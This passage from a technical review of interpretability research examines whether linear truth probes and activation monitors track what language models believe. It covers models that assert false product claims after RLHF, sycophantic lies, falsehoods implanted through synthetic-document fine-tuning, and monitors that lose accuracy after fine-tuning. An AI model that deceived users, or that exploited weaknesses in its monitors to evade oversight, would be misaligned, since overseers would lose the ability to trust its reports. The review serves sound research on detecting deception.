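To find out whether the model no longer represented the facts or had stopped reporting them, Liang and colleagues measured its belief by asking it a multiple-choice question and taking the probability of the first token of its reply. This measure uses the model's output rather than its activations, so it is not a linear probe. It is the same kind of measure as the choice probabilities in *Knowingly Wrong* and has the same weakness: RLHF may have changed the model's sales talk without changing how it answers multiple-choice questions.

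They then calculated how closely the model's claims follow this belief. With $p$ for the probability the model gives to a statement being true, and $y = 1$ if it asserts the statement and $0$ if it denies it, the *Bullshit Index* is

$$\text{BI} = 1 - |r|, \qquad r = \frac{\mu_{1} - \mu_{0}}{\sigma_p}\sqrt{q(1-q)}.$$

Here $\mu_1$ and $\mu_0$ are the average beliefs for asserted and denied statements, $\sigma_p$ is the standard deviation of the beliefs, and $q$ is the share of statements that the model asserts.

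Suppose a model's beliefs in four statements are 0.9, 0.7, 0.3 and 0.1 (again invented). If it asserts the first two and denies the others, then $\mu_1 = 0.8$, $\mu_0 = 0.2$ and $\sigma_p \approx 0.316$, so $r \approx 0.95$ and the index is 0.05. If it denies only the third, $r$ falls to about 0.37 and the index rises to 0.63. If it denies the first two and asserts the last two, $r \approx -0.95$ and the index is again 0.05. The index is low for a consistent liar because its claims depend on the truth as closely as an honest model's do. Only the sign of $r$ distinguishes the two, just as an AUROC near 0 would indicate the reverse of one near 1.

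After RLHF, the model's claims followed the table much less closely, with Cramér's V (a measure of association from 0 to 1) falling from 0.575 to 0.269. Its measured beliefs stayed closer to the table than its claims did, and Liang and colleagues conclude that the model became less committed to reporting the truth, not more confused about it.

This conclusion is best supported where the table shows that the product lacks the feature, because the fact is then in the prompt, as the secret bit was in Jayabahu's game. But positive claims rose most, by nearly 64 percentage points, where the table didn't show whether the product had the feature. In those cases, there was no true answer about the feature for the model to conceal. A truth probe could at most have shown that the model represented the feature as unknown while promising the customer that the product had it.

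## Training that makes the probe score the falsehood as true

Some researchers train a model to change what it accepts as true, not only what it answers. They may want the model to take a safety test for a real situation, which makes the test more informative, or to absorb plausible errors about a dangerous technology, which makes the model less helpful to someone who wants to misuse it. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) compared three ways of implanting false claims, mostly in Llama 3.3 70B. They judged success by whether the model applied a claim in related tasks and kept to it when challenged, and whether a truth probe scored it as true.

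### Four kinds of claim and three ways to implant them

The 24 main claims fall into four classes, according to how much of the model's existing knowledge they contradict:

| Class | Claims | Example | What it contradicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Events after the model's training data ends | 5 | An uprising against Syria's Assad regime failed in December 2024 | nothing the model has read |
| Recent events before that date | 5 | The golfer Dustin Johnson turned down LIV Golf in 2022 | news reports |
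| Subtle technical errors | 5 | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air | expert knowledge |
| Egregious errors | 9 | Gravity weakens with the cube of distance | basic knowledge of the world |

For each claim, the researchers wrote several paragraphs describing a world in which it is true, including background, supporting evidence and consequences. If the claim is a different law of gravity, for example, the description has to specify whether a year on Earth is still the same length.

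The simplest way to implant the claim was a persuasive prompt. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote 20 system prompts for each claim, and the researchers used the most effective one. They also tried AlphaEdit, which edits the model's weights directly. It finds a layer that stores an association and changes the weights there, so that "the optimal temperature for cake baking" leads to 450°F instead of 350°F. AlphaEdit did badly on nearly every measure because it tended to implant one detail of the description without the rest.

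The third method was synthetic document fine-tuning. A language model invents types of document, such as news articles and textbooks, then ideas for individual documents, and then writes and revises the documents, all of which treat the claim as true. The researchers used LoRA to train the target model on 40,000 of these documents, each about 500 tokens long, mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages. They also put a short tag before every synthetic document and did not train the model to produce the tag. Without the web pages and the tag, the model tended to bring up the implanted claim in unrelated conversations.

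Prompting and document training both led the models to use the implanted claims in practical tasks, such as writing code for a smart oven, and in rough estimates that depended on the claims only through several steps of reasoning.

### What the standard probe shows

The standard probe was a logistic regression at layer 35, applied to the last token of an answer to a multiple-choice question. Slocum and colleagues fitted it on 200 right and wrong answers about an entity's category, such as whether a text about a Colombian airline concerns a company or an artist. According to their main text, they fitted it on the edited model, so it is a refitted probe. It also worked on Marks and Tegmark's simple true and false statements.

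They then applied the probe to 40 questions about each implanted claim. Each question had one answer that fitted the claim and one that fitted the facts, and the probe scored both. With $p$ for the probe's probability that an answer is true, the *implanted belief rate* over $N$ questions is

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}\big[p(\text{implanted}_i) > \tfrac12\big]\cdot\mathbf{1}\big[p(\text{original}_i) < \tfrac12\big].$$

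A question counts as a success only if the probe scores the false statement as true and the true statement as false. If the probe scores both the inverse cube law and the inverse square law as true, the question counts as a failure, even if the inverse cube law has the higher score.

For most claims, with egregious ones the main exception, the probe usually scored the implanted claim as true and the original fact as false after both prompting and document training. Mallen and colleagues had found the reverse in their Alice-and-Bob models.

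The rate was more moderate when the claims appeared in short chat replies instead of multiple-choice answers. The probe is less trustworthy on chat replies because it also scored many of the false ones as true in the original model.

### Why a flipped reading does not prove a changed belief

The result for prompting is more surprising. Slocum and colleagues write in their introduction that prompted claims have internal representations distinct from those of genuine knowledge, a sign that the model "knows" they are false, but their own standard probe shows the opposite. The prompted models differed instead in how they behaved when challenged.

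The researchers challenged the models in three ways. They told the model that it had just been fine-tuned on something false and should answer from first principles. They asked it to find the errors in a text that asserted the claim. They also had Claude Sonnet 4 argue against the claim over four turns. Prompted models often abandoned the false claim. One had stated that Kansas voters removed abortion protections from the state constitution in 2022, when they had voted to keep them. After three rounds of objections, it conceded that its account was "indeed problematic". Models trained on documents mostly maintained all but the egregious claims, and often cited supporting details from the invented world.

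Letting a document-trained model reason for longer made little difference. In one transcript, Qwen3-32B recalled that 350°F is the common advice for cakes but still settled on 450°F, so it had retained the true figure after training.

A probe can therefore score a claim as true in a model that will drop the claim a few turns later. Label ambiguity is a likely explanation, though Slocum and colleagues did not test it. In the questions about companies and artists, the right category is presumably also the one the model would choose, so a probe fitted on those answers may have learned which answer the model favours in the current context. Both training and a persuasive system prompt change which answer the model favours. Jayabahu's experiments suggest that a model need not believe a truth that can be decoded from it, and the same caution applies to falsehoods.

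The probe is more informative if the experimenter also applies it while the model is being challenged. When Slocum and colleagues probed models with the instruction "answer from first principles" in the prompt, the implanted belief rate fell more for prompted models than for document-trained ones. Similarly, a model told to *pretend* the claim was true did well on direct questions about it, but did poorly once the researchers told it to scrutinise its reasoning.

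### A probe fitted to catch the implanted claims

The standard probe measures whether an implanted claim resembles ordinary truths. Slocum and colleagues also ran a stricter test of whether any single direction can separate implanted falsehoods from truths. They used synthetic documents to implant 20 false and 20 true facts in a single model, the smaller Llama 3.1 8B. They added 20 topics on which the model had received no such training.

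They fitted a linear probe at layer 15 on 59 topics, using the real truth values as labels, tested it on the one left out, and repeated this for each topic. On the false topics, the correct label differs from the answer the model has learned to give, so a probe that only tracks the model's preferred answer would fit the data badly. This resembles Jayabahu's remedy of fitting on allies and rivals together. The implanted *true* facts are a control, because without them the probe could succeed by recognising anything from synthetic documents.

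The stricter probe identified most of the implanted falsehoods. It missed all of those about events after the model's training cutoff, and three of the five about recent events before the cutoff. Slocum and colleagues call the falsehoods it missed *linearly indiscriminable* from genuine knowledge.

The later events are weak evidence that training can overwrite a truth, because the original training data didn't include the real outcomes. The model should treat a false report about 2025 like any other new information. The three earlier events are stronger evidence, since the original training data contradicted the false claims about them. But three is a small number, and the test can only find a direction that the missed claim shares with the other 59 topics. A direction specific to Dustin Johnson's career could still exist, but it would be hard to show that a direction fitted on one topic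 had anything to do with truth.

Slocum and colleagues warn that when the stricter probe catches a claim, this does not show that the model privately disbelieves it. They broke down a similar probe into interpretable features to see what it was using. Some were what one would expect from a truth probe, such as a feature that responds to false statements about geography. But a feature that responds to hypothetical questions, such as how much helium it would take to lift an elephant, counted towards "false", and features that respond to words for what is normal or conventional counted towards "true".

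The last group probably reflects how the documents were written. Words of surprise appear much more often in the synthetic documents than in web text, perhaps because a writer who reports that bakers use 450°F tends to present it as news. A probe could then detect the claim by its association with surprise. The implanted true facts control for this only to the extent that the documents about them express as much surprise.

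Training on a narrow set of documents also leaves traces in a model's activations that are unrelated to truth. Slocum and colleagues compared a small model's activations on unrelated web text before and after training on synthetic documents alone. The average difference corresponded to words about the implanted claim, and adding more of that difference to the activations made the model write text resembling the training documents. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) reports that such traces shrink with fewer training documents or with unrelated text mixed in. When Slocum's team left the implanted true facts out of the stricter probe's fitting data, which allowed the probe to use such traces, it caught more of the claims about earlier events but still missed all the claims about later ones.

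### A model trained to accept facts from its prompt

Synthetic document fine-tuning needs a new training run for every set of claims. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, tried to train a single model that accepts any fact placed inside a special tag in its system prompt. They trained their main version of Qwen3-8B on documents about 1,025 facts, mostly false, and placed a tag stating the relevant fact before each document. They tested on false facts that had not appeared in training.

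Their *belief rate* is the share of responses that act on the fact without mentioning where it came from. On simple questions, it rose from 0.09 in the original model to 0.86 after training on 10,000 facts. In a second stage, they used reinforcement learning to reward responses that accepted the fact and never mentioned the tag. They acknowledge that this could teach a model not to mention the tag without changing what it believes, so they also looked at the activations.

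They did not use a truth probe for this. Their instrument was the *Jacobian lens*, a refinement of the logit lens. Before applying the output matrix $W_U$, it multiplies the activation by a fitted matrix $J_\ell$, which approximates the effect of layer $\ell$ on the final layer:

$$\text{scores} = W_U\,\text{Norm}(J_\ell\, h_\ell).$$

The researchers fitted the lens on 24 general texts, with no labels for truth. At each position they counted how many of the ten highest-scoring tokens were words such as "false", "wrong" and "mistaken", in English or Chinese. These are the average counts over layers 16 to 28, just after the model has read the tagged fact:

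| Model | Fact in the tag | Words for falsity among the top ten |
|---|---|---|
| Original | false | 0.534 |
| Original | true | 0.007 |
| Trained on documents about one false fact | that fact | 0.006 |
| Trained on documents about one false fact | a different false fact | 0.324 |
| Trained to accept tagged facts | false, not in training | 0.013 |
| Trained to accept tagged facts | true | 0.010 |

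The original model thus represents the false fact as false almost at once, but the model trained on tagged facts does not. A low count could also mean that training had changed the representation so that the old lens could no longer detect it. Sutradhar and Roger therefore fitted a new lens on each trained model, and the difference between false and true tagged facts was still at most 0.004.

They also placed Marks and Tegmark's false statements in the system prompt with and without the tag. The original model's count was 1.46 with the tag and 1.74 without it. The trained models' count was 0.01 or less with the tag and 0.31 to 0.34 without it, so the lens can still detect falsity in these models. But the count without the tag also fell by about four fifths, so training weakened the signal of falsity for false statements in a system prompt whether or not they were tagged.

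The lens readings fit two explanations. The model may treat a tagged statement as true. Alternatively, it may have learned that a tag makes words like "wrong" irrelevant, but still represent the statement as false in a form that the lens does not translate into those words. A truth probe fitted on tagged and untagged statements could help distinguish between these explanations.

The models' behaviour partly supports the first account. When a user objected twice, the original model kept to the false fact in 0.6% of conversations, the model trained on tagged documents in 47%, and the version with reinforcement learning in 55%. The version with reinforcement learning was less likely to keep to facts with higher falsity counts (correlation −0.37), but the model trained on documents alone showed no such relationship (0.03). The lens therefore separates the original model from the trained ones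 better than it predicts which facts a trained model will defend.

Events after the end of the training data were easy to implant with documents about a single fact, but the tag worked less well on them. Lacking other information about the event, the model tended to attribute the fact to the prompt. After document training, the larger Qwen3.6-27B acted on tagged facts about 90% of the time but usually mentioned their source, so its belief rate was at most 0.2.

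### Truth probes after belief grafting

Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-training Interventions, Ex Post Facto*, found that implanting a falsehood by training on synthetic documents can also make a model treat unrelated fictional things as real, which they call *reality drift*. The original Qwen3-14B gave the Tyrell Corporation, from the film *Blade Runner*, a 3% chance of being real. After training on documents about an invented AI company, it gave a 53% chance.

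They propose *grafting* to reduce the damage. Researchers normally train on the documents after post-training, when the model is already an assistant. Nutter and colleagues instead train the base model and add the resulting change in weights to the assistant:

$$\theta_{\text{grafted}} = \theta_{\text{assistant}} + \Delta, \qquad \Delta = \text{the change learned by the base model}.$$

The grafted model was as confident as the directly trained one that the invented AI company was real, but it gave the Tyrell Corporation only an 18% chance of being real.

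Nutter and colleagues checked these results with frozen truth probes. They fitted logistic regression probes on the original assistant, using 1,600 simple statements about cities, numbers, translations and general facts. They measured how well the probes still separated ordinary true and false statements, and how well they separated real people, places and things from fictional and made-up ones. The table gives average AUROCs over four sets of documents:

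| Model | Ordinary facts, plain text | Ordinary facts, generic system prompt | Real or not real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B, original | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.84 |
| Qwen3-14B, grafted | 0.99 | 0.93 | 0.75 |
| Qwen3-14B, trained directly | 0.98 | 0.89 | 0.65 |
| Llama-3.3-70B, original | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.84 |
| Llama-3.3-70B, grafted | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.83 |
| Llama-3.3-70B, trained directly | 0.96 | 0.95 | 0.82 |

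In the directly trained Qwen, the probe lost 0.19 on telling real things from made-up ones, but much less on ordinary facts. The old truth direction still worked, so a general failure of the probe can explain only part of the loss. In Llama, the probe's ranking hardly changed, but the gap between its average scores for real and made-up things shrank from 28.6 to 11.1 percentage points.

Qwen became more willing to say that made-up things were real, but the probe's scores changed mainly for real things. Their average fell from 76% to 60%, while the average for made-up things rose only from 45% to 50%. After further supervised training on chats in which the model hides the behaviour it learned from the documents, the probe still separated real from unreal things, with an AUROC of 0.91, higher than in the original model.

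Reality drift makes it harder to show that training has implanted one particular belief. If the model has become more likely to accept falsehoods in general, a probe may score the target claim as true for the same reason that the model now treats invented companies as real. Sutradhar and Roger found the same side effect when they trained Qwen3-8B on documents about a single false fact. The model's average probability that an invented entity was real rose from 0.008 to 0.343. Experimenters should therefore report the probe's scores on unrelated falsehoods as well as on the implanted one.

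The masked tag that Slocum's team used seems to help with this. In Nutter and colleagues' experiments, a similar tag cut the directly trained Qwen's belief in made-up things from 59% to 28% and raised the frozen probe's score on ordinary facts under the generic prompt from 0.89 to 0.96. However, the tag also made the model show less of the behaviour the documents described.

Grafting also worked for five ordinary false claims, where the researchers measured belief with open-ended questions instead of a probe. The directly trained Qwen scored 93 out of 100 for belief, and the grafted one scored 82. When the researchers stopped direct training early, at the grafted model's level of belief, the grafted model was better at telling real things from made-up ones and lost much less general ability.

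### Which falsehoods come to read as true

How well document training works depends most on the claim's plausibility. The probability that the original model gave to the false option in a multiple-choice question accounted for nearly 60% of the variation between claims on most of the behavioural measures that Slocum and colleagues used. The plausibility ratings that the model gave when asked predicted much less. A model trained to accept the inverse cube law, one of the highly implausible "egregious" claims, used it to solve physics problems but identified it as false when asked to criticise a text that asserted it.

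The model's belief also depends on how the training documents are written. Slocum and colleagues started from poor documents and improved one feature at a time. Making the documents agree with the description of the invented world, and state its claims more directly, strengthened belief considerably. Making them look more realistic did much less, and attributing the claims to famous institutions made no difference. For a fixed number of documents, greater variety hardly changed the model's answers to direct questions but made the model much more likely to use the claim elsewhere. These comparisons measured behaviour, so it is an inference that the probe would respond to the same features.

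It also seems to matter whether the data describe a world where the falsehood is true or come from an order to give a certain answer, as in the single-fact experiment by Villegas-Suarez and colleagues. Slocum and colleagues implanted claims about as well with synthetic chats as with documents, provided the model trained on both the user's and the assistant's words, so the question-and-answer format is not the obstacle.

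A model may even learn a description as true when the text around it says it is false. In a discussion of *Negation Neglect*, a paper on models' failure to learn negations, one of its authors mentions rough early tests with retracted scientific papers. Some models repeated a paper's conclusions when asked about the subject, but reported the retraction when asked about the paper itself. This is only suggestive, because the training data may also have included copies from before the retraction.

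The Alice-and-Bob models had almost none of these advantages. Bob's answers followed an arbitrary rule and came with no explanation of why they might be true. A model could learn to produce them without revising anything else it had learned about cities or sums, which may be another reason a probe could still find the truth.

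## Whether a probe still works after the model is trained further

A truth probe is fitted to one particular set of weights, but developers usually change those weights with further training. They turn base models into assistants, train them to flatter users less, reward them for writing working code and fine-tune them for individual customers. This training is not meant to teach falsehoods or to change the activations a probe reads, but it may change those activations by accident. If ordinary training already makes truth probes less accurate, a probe's lower score after a model is trained on false answers may have little to do with the answers being false.

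### Telling a moved direction from lost information

An experimenter can find out what training did by testing two probes on the trained model: a frozen one, fitted before the training, and one refitted afterward. If only the frozen probe fails, the information is still linearly readable but its direction has moved. If both fail, the information is no longer linearly readable, at least at that layer and position. The prompts have to stay the same, because changing them can also make frozen and refitted probes disagree, even without any training.

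Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026), in *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training*, tested whether a probe still works after further training, using public checkpoints of Olmo 3 7B saved at intervals while its developers rewarded it for correct code. Their probe is meant to identify a task named in the prompt rather than whether a statement is true. Each prompt pairs several names with tasks, adds filler text, and asks which task belongs to one of the names. The probe has to recover that task at the last position.

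| Probe | Accuracy before the reward training | Accuracy at the last checkpoint | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen | 0.864 | 0.714 | 0.150 |
| Refitted at each checkpoint | 0.864 | 0.792 | 0.072 |

Ravulapalli and Chadha warn against attributing 0.072 of the frozen probe's loss to lost information and the remaining 0.078 to a moved direction. The gap shows that the old probe has become less compatible with the later checkpoints, but not how much each cause contributed.

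The subtraction could be wrong for several reasons. A refitted probe is trained on a limited number of examples, so it may do worse if further training of the model adds unrelated variation to the activations, even if no information is missing. The information may also have moved to another layer or taken a form that a linear probe can't use. And a frozen probe that chooses among many answers can lose accuracy when training shifts all the activations by the same amount, because the shift changes the ranking of the answers without rotating the activations. The refitted probe's loss of accuracy may also not be general. With ten pairs in the prompt, the model's own accuracy fell from 0.590 to 0.510 over 2,400 training steps, but a refitted probe's accuracy showed no clear trend.

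A frozen probe that still works doesn't show that the direction stayed put. Suppose that the scores of true and false statements follow normal distributions, and that activations within each group vary equally in every direction. Let $d$ be the distance between the two groups' averages in standard deviations, and $\Phi$ the cumulative normal distribution. The best probe then has an AUROC of $\Phi(d/\sqrt{2})$, and a probe at an angle $\theta$ to it has

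$$\text{AUROC}(\theta) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{d\cos\theta}{\sqrt{2}}\right).$$

If the best probe scores 0.99, a frozen probe at 45 degrees to it scores 0.95, and one at 60 degrees scores 0.88. If the best probe scores 0.80, the same angles give 0.72 and 0.66. Testing on easy statements can therefore miss a rotation that testing on harder ones would detect.

Real activations vary much more in some directions than in others, so the ordinary angle between two probes is a poor guide to how similarly they score statements. Ying and colleagues estimate that their data from Llama-3.3-70B, whose activations are 8,192-dimensional, effectively vary in fewer than 100 dimensions. They therefore weighted the cosine similarity between probes by how much the test activations vary in each direction, which amounts to correlating the two probes' scores on the same data. The weighted similarity explained 98%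 of the variation in how well a probe fitted on one dataset worked on another, compared with 56% for ordinary cosine similarity. They compared datasets, not stages of training, but the same caution should apply when the cosine between an old and a new probe is low, as it was after emergent misalignment, because the two probes may still rank statements in nearly the same order.

### From base model to assistant

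Post-training is usually the biggest change a model undergoes after it has learned to predict text. On simple statements, truth probes survive it with almost no loss. Du, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, fitted difference-of-means probes on five sets of statements and tested them on a sixth. They did this for the base version of Llama-3.1-8B, its assistant version, and an intermediate version with supervised training only. The table gives the percentage of statements that the probes classified correctly:

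| Test statements | Base probe on base model | Assistant's own probe on assistant | Base probe on assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | 81.1 | 94.7 | 95.9 |
| Spanish translations | 97.2 | 95.2 | 98.9 |
| Inventors | 92.7 | 88.7 | 92.2 |
| Animal classes | 97.2 | 98.8 | 96.5 |
| Symbols of elements | 92.0 | 96.2 | 95.1 |
| General facts | 77.1 | 82.5 | 80.9 |

The frozen base probe beat the assistant's own probe on three of the six sets and lost on the other three, never by more than four points. On the intermediate model, the differences were at most about two points. Refitting therefore did not improve accuracy on average. On cities, the base probe was much more accurate on the assistant than on the base model, so post-training seems to have separated true from false more clearly along a direction that already existed.

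The base model's direction also still affected the assistant's output. Du and colleagues added it to the assistant's activations, or subtracted it, to switch the assistant's answers between "TRUE" and "FALSE". On a scale where 0 means no effect and 1 means a complete reversal, the base model's direction scored 0.66 to 0.90 and the assistant's own direction scored 0.62 to 0.88.

Not every direction survives post-training this well. Du and colleagues repeated the comparison for *refusal*, or turning down harmful requests. Removing the assistant's own refusal direction cut its refusals of such requests from 98% to 1%, but removing the base model's direction cut them only to 95%. Models learn to refuse largely during post-training, whereas they learn which country a city is in much earlier. It makes sense that training would preserve a distinction the model already had better than one it was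 still learning.

Du and colleagues read the activations just before the model wrote "TRUE" or "FALSE". On simple facts that answer is usually correct, so their truth probes and interventions may have followed the model's upcoming answer rather than the truth of the statement.

Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, studied a case where the answer and the truth come apart before post-training and agree after it. The study covers six base models with 4 to 12 billion parameters and their assistant versions. Each model judged 748 pairs of negated statements such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China." Probes refitted on these statements were nearly perfect in every model, before and after post-training. The answers of several base models were not. Laubrock reports a measure called $d'$, which equals $\sqrt{2}\,\Phi^{-1}(\text{AUROC})$, and the table gives the equivalent AUROCs for two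 models at the first stage of post-training, supervised fine-tuning:

| Score on negated statements | OLMo 2, base | OLMo 2, fine-tuned | Apertus 1.5, base | Apertus 1.5, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model's answers | 0.71 | 0.99 | 0.27 | 1.00 |
| Probe fitted on negated statements | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Probe fitted on plain statements | 0.18 | 0.69 | 0.16 | 0.98 |

The base version of Apertus mostly ranked false statements above true ones, even though a probe could separate the two perfectly. Fine-tuning corrected its answers. Two Gemma 3 models improved similarly, but their base versions rarely gave either answer word, so those results are less reliable. The base versions of Qwen3 and OLMo 3 already answered correctly.

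The third row shows that fine-tuning changed the relation between plain and negated statements. This complicates the reading suggested by the first two rows, that fine-tuning changed only how the model uses its information. In the base models, a probe fitted on plain statements ranked negated ones backwards, as in the earlier experiments on negation. After fine-tuning, the same kind of probe, refitted on the new model, ranked them in the right order. A test with only negated statements would have missed this change because the refitted probe was already at its ceiling.

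Activation patching also suggests that fine-tuning changed the representation of the statements, at least in OLMo 2. Laubrock copied only the fine-tuned model's activations for the words of the statement into the base model, one layer at a time. At layer 12, this transferred 82% of the improvement. In Apertus, the statement's activations never transferred more than 23%, and most of the improvement came from the positions after the statement. The result for OLMo 2 persisted when the statement came before the question, so it was not just an effect of processing the statement with the question already in context.

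On a more varied set of facts, where the probes' scores were below their ceiling, post-training had little effect on refitted probes in most model families. The exception was OLMo 3, where the probes' AUROC fell from about 0.91 to 0.88 and the answers' AUROC fell from 0.87 to 0.83. Both would be expected to fall if some information had become harder to read, although the drops are small.

### Where in the prompt an old probe fails

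A frozen probe's success also depends on where in the model its activations are taken from. Laubrock tested this most fully on another judgment, whether a human or an AI wrote a German text. He fitted probes on one checkpoint, tested them on the other, and compared them with probes fitted and tested on the same checkpoint. He standardised each checkpoint's activations separately, so a simple shift or change of scale could not make the probes perform worse.

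Old probes applied to the words of the text lost at most 0.15 in $d'$ on average at any depth. At the last position of the prompt, the loss grew with depth and reached 0.7 to 1.9 in the top third of the network. For example, a loss of 1.1 would lower an AUROC of 0.93 to 0.76. The contrast is less certain than it appears, because many of the probes over the text were at their ceiling. However, short chat messages left room for a larger loss, and none appeared.

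For truth judgments, Laubrock had activations only from the last position. In the top third of the network, $d'$ fell by 0.5 to 1.1 for these judgments and for judgments of whether hotel reviews were genuine, except on the negated statements in OLMo 2, which showed no loss. This seems to conflict with Du and colleagues, who found near-perfect transfer at the same position. However, they read a single layer, chosen because it encoded truth strongly, while Laubrock's largest losses were close to the output. Du and colleagues also tested different statements and measured accuracy instead of $d'$, so depth may not fully explain the difference.

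The model assembles its answer at the last token position, and post-training changes answers a great deal. A truth probe is probably more likely to keep working after further training if it reads middle-layer activations from the statement's tokens instead. But, as with the panel prompts, a probe there may miss a falsehood that arises later in the computation.

Refitting didn't always restore the reading at the last position. In four of the six model families, refitted authorship probes were also weaker on at least one set of texts after post-training. In Gemma 3 4B, for instance, they lost 0.52 on newspaper articles and 0.90 on textbook summaries. Post-training can also make a probe more accurate. Ravulapalli and Chadha found that supervised fine-tuning of OLMo 2 7B raised a probe's accuracy on their names-and-tasks problem from 0.787 to 0.953, while the model's own failures fell from 194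 to 58 out of 400.

A training experiment by Laubrock shows that a small amount of data can change which information a model's answers follow. He fine-tuned the base version of OLMo 2 on 20,000 ordinary conversations, with or without about 2,000 correctly labelled judgments of whether a human or an AI had written a news article. Adding the judgments raised the AUROC of the model's answers for separating human from AI news from about 0.42 to nearly 1, but lowered it to 0.34 on chat messages. The features that mark AI writing in news don't mark it in chats, and the model's answers on the chats followed a probe fitted on news in the base model.

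The probes over the text changed little during this training, so the model seems to have learned to use a distinction it already represented, even where that distinction was misleading. Training on false answers might similarly leave the representation in place while teaching the model to answer the opposite of what it represents as true. Laubrock did not test this directly. The labels in his other conditions were random or followed a stereotype about formal writing, and none were systematically reversed.

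### Sycophantic falsehoods after post-training

Simple statements about cities may be the easiest case for an old probe. Ying and colleagues compared base and chat versions of several models on sycophantic lies, where a model abandons its own answer for the user's. They fitted probes on four other kinds of truth: definitions, empirical facts, logic and fiction. In the base versions of Llama's 8- and 70-billion-parameter models, these probes detected sycophantic lies with an AUROC of 0.74. In the chat versions, it was 0.59 for the smaller model and 0.62 for the larger one. The probes' directions were also less similar to the direction for sycophantic lies in the chat versions. Qwen models showed the same pattern.

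The drop occurred because post-training moved the representations of sycophantic lies away from those of ordinary falsehoods, so a probe fitted on facts now misses most sycophantic lies. Llama-3.3-70B still had the information, since the probe fitted on all domains together could recover it. Ying and colleagues fitted the probes separately in each model, so probes left over from before post-training can't explain the drop.

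If a developer uses a list of cities and countries to recheck a probe after further training, both the frozen and the refitted probe could pass while doing little better than guessing on the falsehoods the developer cares about. The check has to include examples of those falsehoods, which someone must first collect.

The size of the change is less certain. A score of 0.74 is weak, even in the base models. The lies are answers that a model changed under pressure, so if the base and chat versions changed their answers to different questions, some of the difference in scores may come from the examples. Ying and colleagues suggest that the new geometry may help explain why chat models are more sycophantic than base models. This is possible, but the evidence is a correlation, and base models can be just as deferential when a panel of sources presses them.

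Training *against* sycophancy seems to leave the underlying signals largely in place. Pandey compared two releases of Llama's 70-billion-parameter model that share the same base weights but differ in post-training:

| Measure | Llama 3.1 | Llama 3.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with mistaken users | 39% | 3.5% |
| Leading attention heads shared by sycophancy and false statements | 57 of 72 | 51 of 72 |
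| Rise in agreement after removing the sycophancy direction | 10.5 points | 27 points |

Agreement fell by a factor of eleven, while the overlap between the two lists of heads shrank only slightly. Pandey infers that the newer post-training suppressed the agreement but left the error signal intact and more influential than before. The effect in the last row is larger partly because a model that rarely agrees has more room to agree more often. The removal raised agreement by about 17% of the possible increase in Llama 3.1 and 28% in Llama 3.3, so the effect still grew, but by much less than in the raw figures. Meta also made other changes between the two releases, and the table contains no probe readings.

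In a more controlled experiment that does include probes, Pandey trained Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-2B on 1,000 pairs of answers designed to discourage sycophancy. The training used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which teaches a model to prefer one of two given answers. Agreement with mistaken users fell from 28% to 2% in Mistral and from 52% to 28% in Gemma. Pandey had decided before the experiment to count probe transfer between sycophancy and false statements as unchanged if its AUROC stayed within 0.05 of its original value. The AUROC moved by less than 0.026 in both models. Similar training on neutral pairs moved it by less than 0.002, so the sycophancy training may have had a slight effect, though well within the margin.

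This is good evidence that a large change in behaviour needn't disturb the relation between two readings. It doesn't show that a probe fitted before the training still works after it, because the measure is how well a probe fitted on one task works on the other. It also doesn't contradict Ying and colleagues, because their comparison spans the whole of post-training, while Pandey's covers a brief LoRA run with 1,000 examples.

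What the model is trained to do also matters. Pandey's models learned to contradict users who were wrong, and an internal signal of error is useful for that. The fact that the signal persisted is therefore weak evidence that it would survive training for dishonesty.

### Routine updates

Companies that deploy language models also use probes as monitors, for example to flag harmful requests or personal data, and then compress or fine-tune the model without changing the monitor. *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (Duan, 2026) tests how such updates affect monitors on Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-7B that look for harmful prompts, high-stakes situations, personal data, and requests the model should refuse. None of them is a truth probe, so the results show how far frozen probes can drift in general but not how far a truth probe would.

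Duan froze each probe, updated the model in one of twelve ways, and scored the probe again on the same held-out prompts. This gave 2,520 comparisons across layers and repeated fits. Some updates only *quantized* the model, storing its numbers with less precision to save memory. Others fine-tuned it with LoRA, or with QLoRA, which applies LoRA to a quantized model.

| Update | Median change in AUROC | Probes that lost at least 0.05 | Probes that fell below 0.70 |
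|---|---|---|---|
| Quantization (three kinds) | −0.002 to −0.006 | 1.9% | none |
| LoRA | −0.037 | 43% | 14% |
| QLoRA | −0.057 | 54% | 14% |

Compressing the model barely affected the probes, but even light fine-tuning often made them noticeably less accurate. Merging the LoRA matrices into the weights made almost no difference, so the decline came from what the model had learned rather than how the software ran it.

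In 42 cases that Duan examined, a refitted probe regained a median of 98% of the AUROC that the frozen probe had lost. By the test described above, the distinctions had therefore mostly moved rather than disappeared. Ravulapalli and Chadha obtained a less favourable result after reward training, where the refitted probe also lost accuracy, but the two studies used different tasks, models and measures.

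How much a probe degraded depended on what it detected. Across all updates, 57% of the probes for personal data lost at least 0.05, compared with 8% of the probes for requests that should be refused. Two of the study's fine-tuning runs taught the models to remove personal data from text, which may have changed what the personal-data probes measured. But another run trained refusal, and the refusal probes stayed comparatively stable, so training on a probe's subject evidently doesn't always degrade the probe.

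Bakker and Louizos (2026), in *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, found larger losses on what seems to be the same distinction. They used the dataset behind Duan's refusal probes to fit probes that separate unsafe prompts from safe ones that resemble them, then fine-tuned two Qwen2.5 models on 256 or 512 examples of refusals. The probes lost 8 to 10 AUROC points in the 3-billion-parameter model and about 5 to 8 points in the 7-billion-parameter one, so a few hundred examples can be enough to make an old probe unreliable. Duan's figure of 8% for refusal probes includes the harmless quantization updates, which accounts for some of the difference, and the two studies also used different fine-tuning data.

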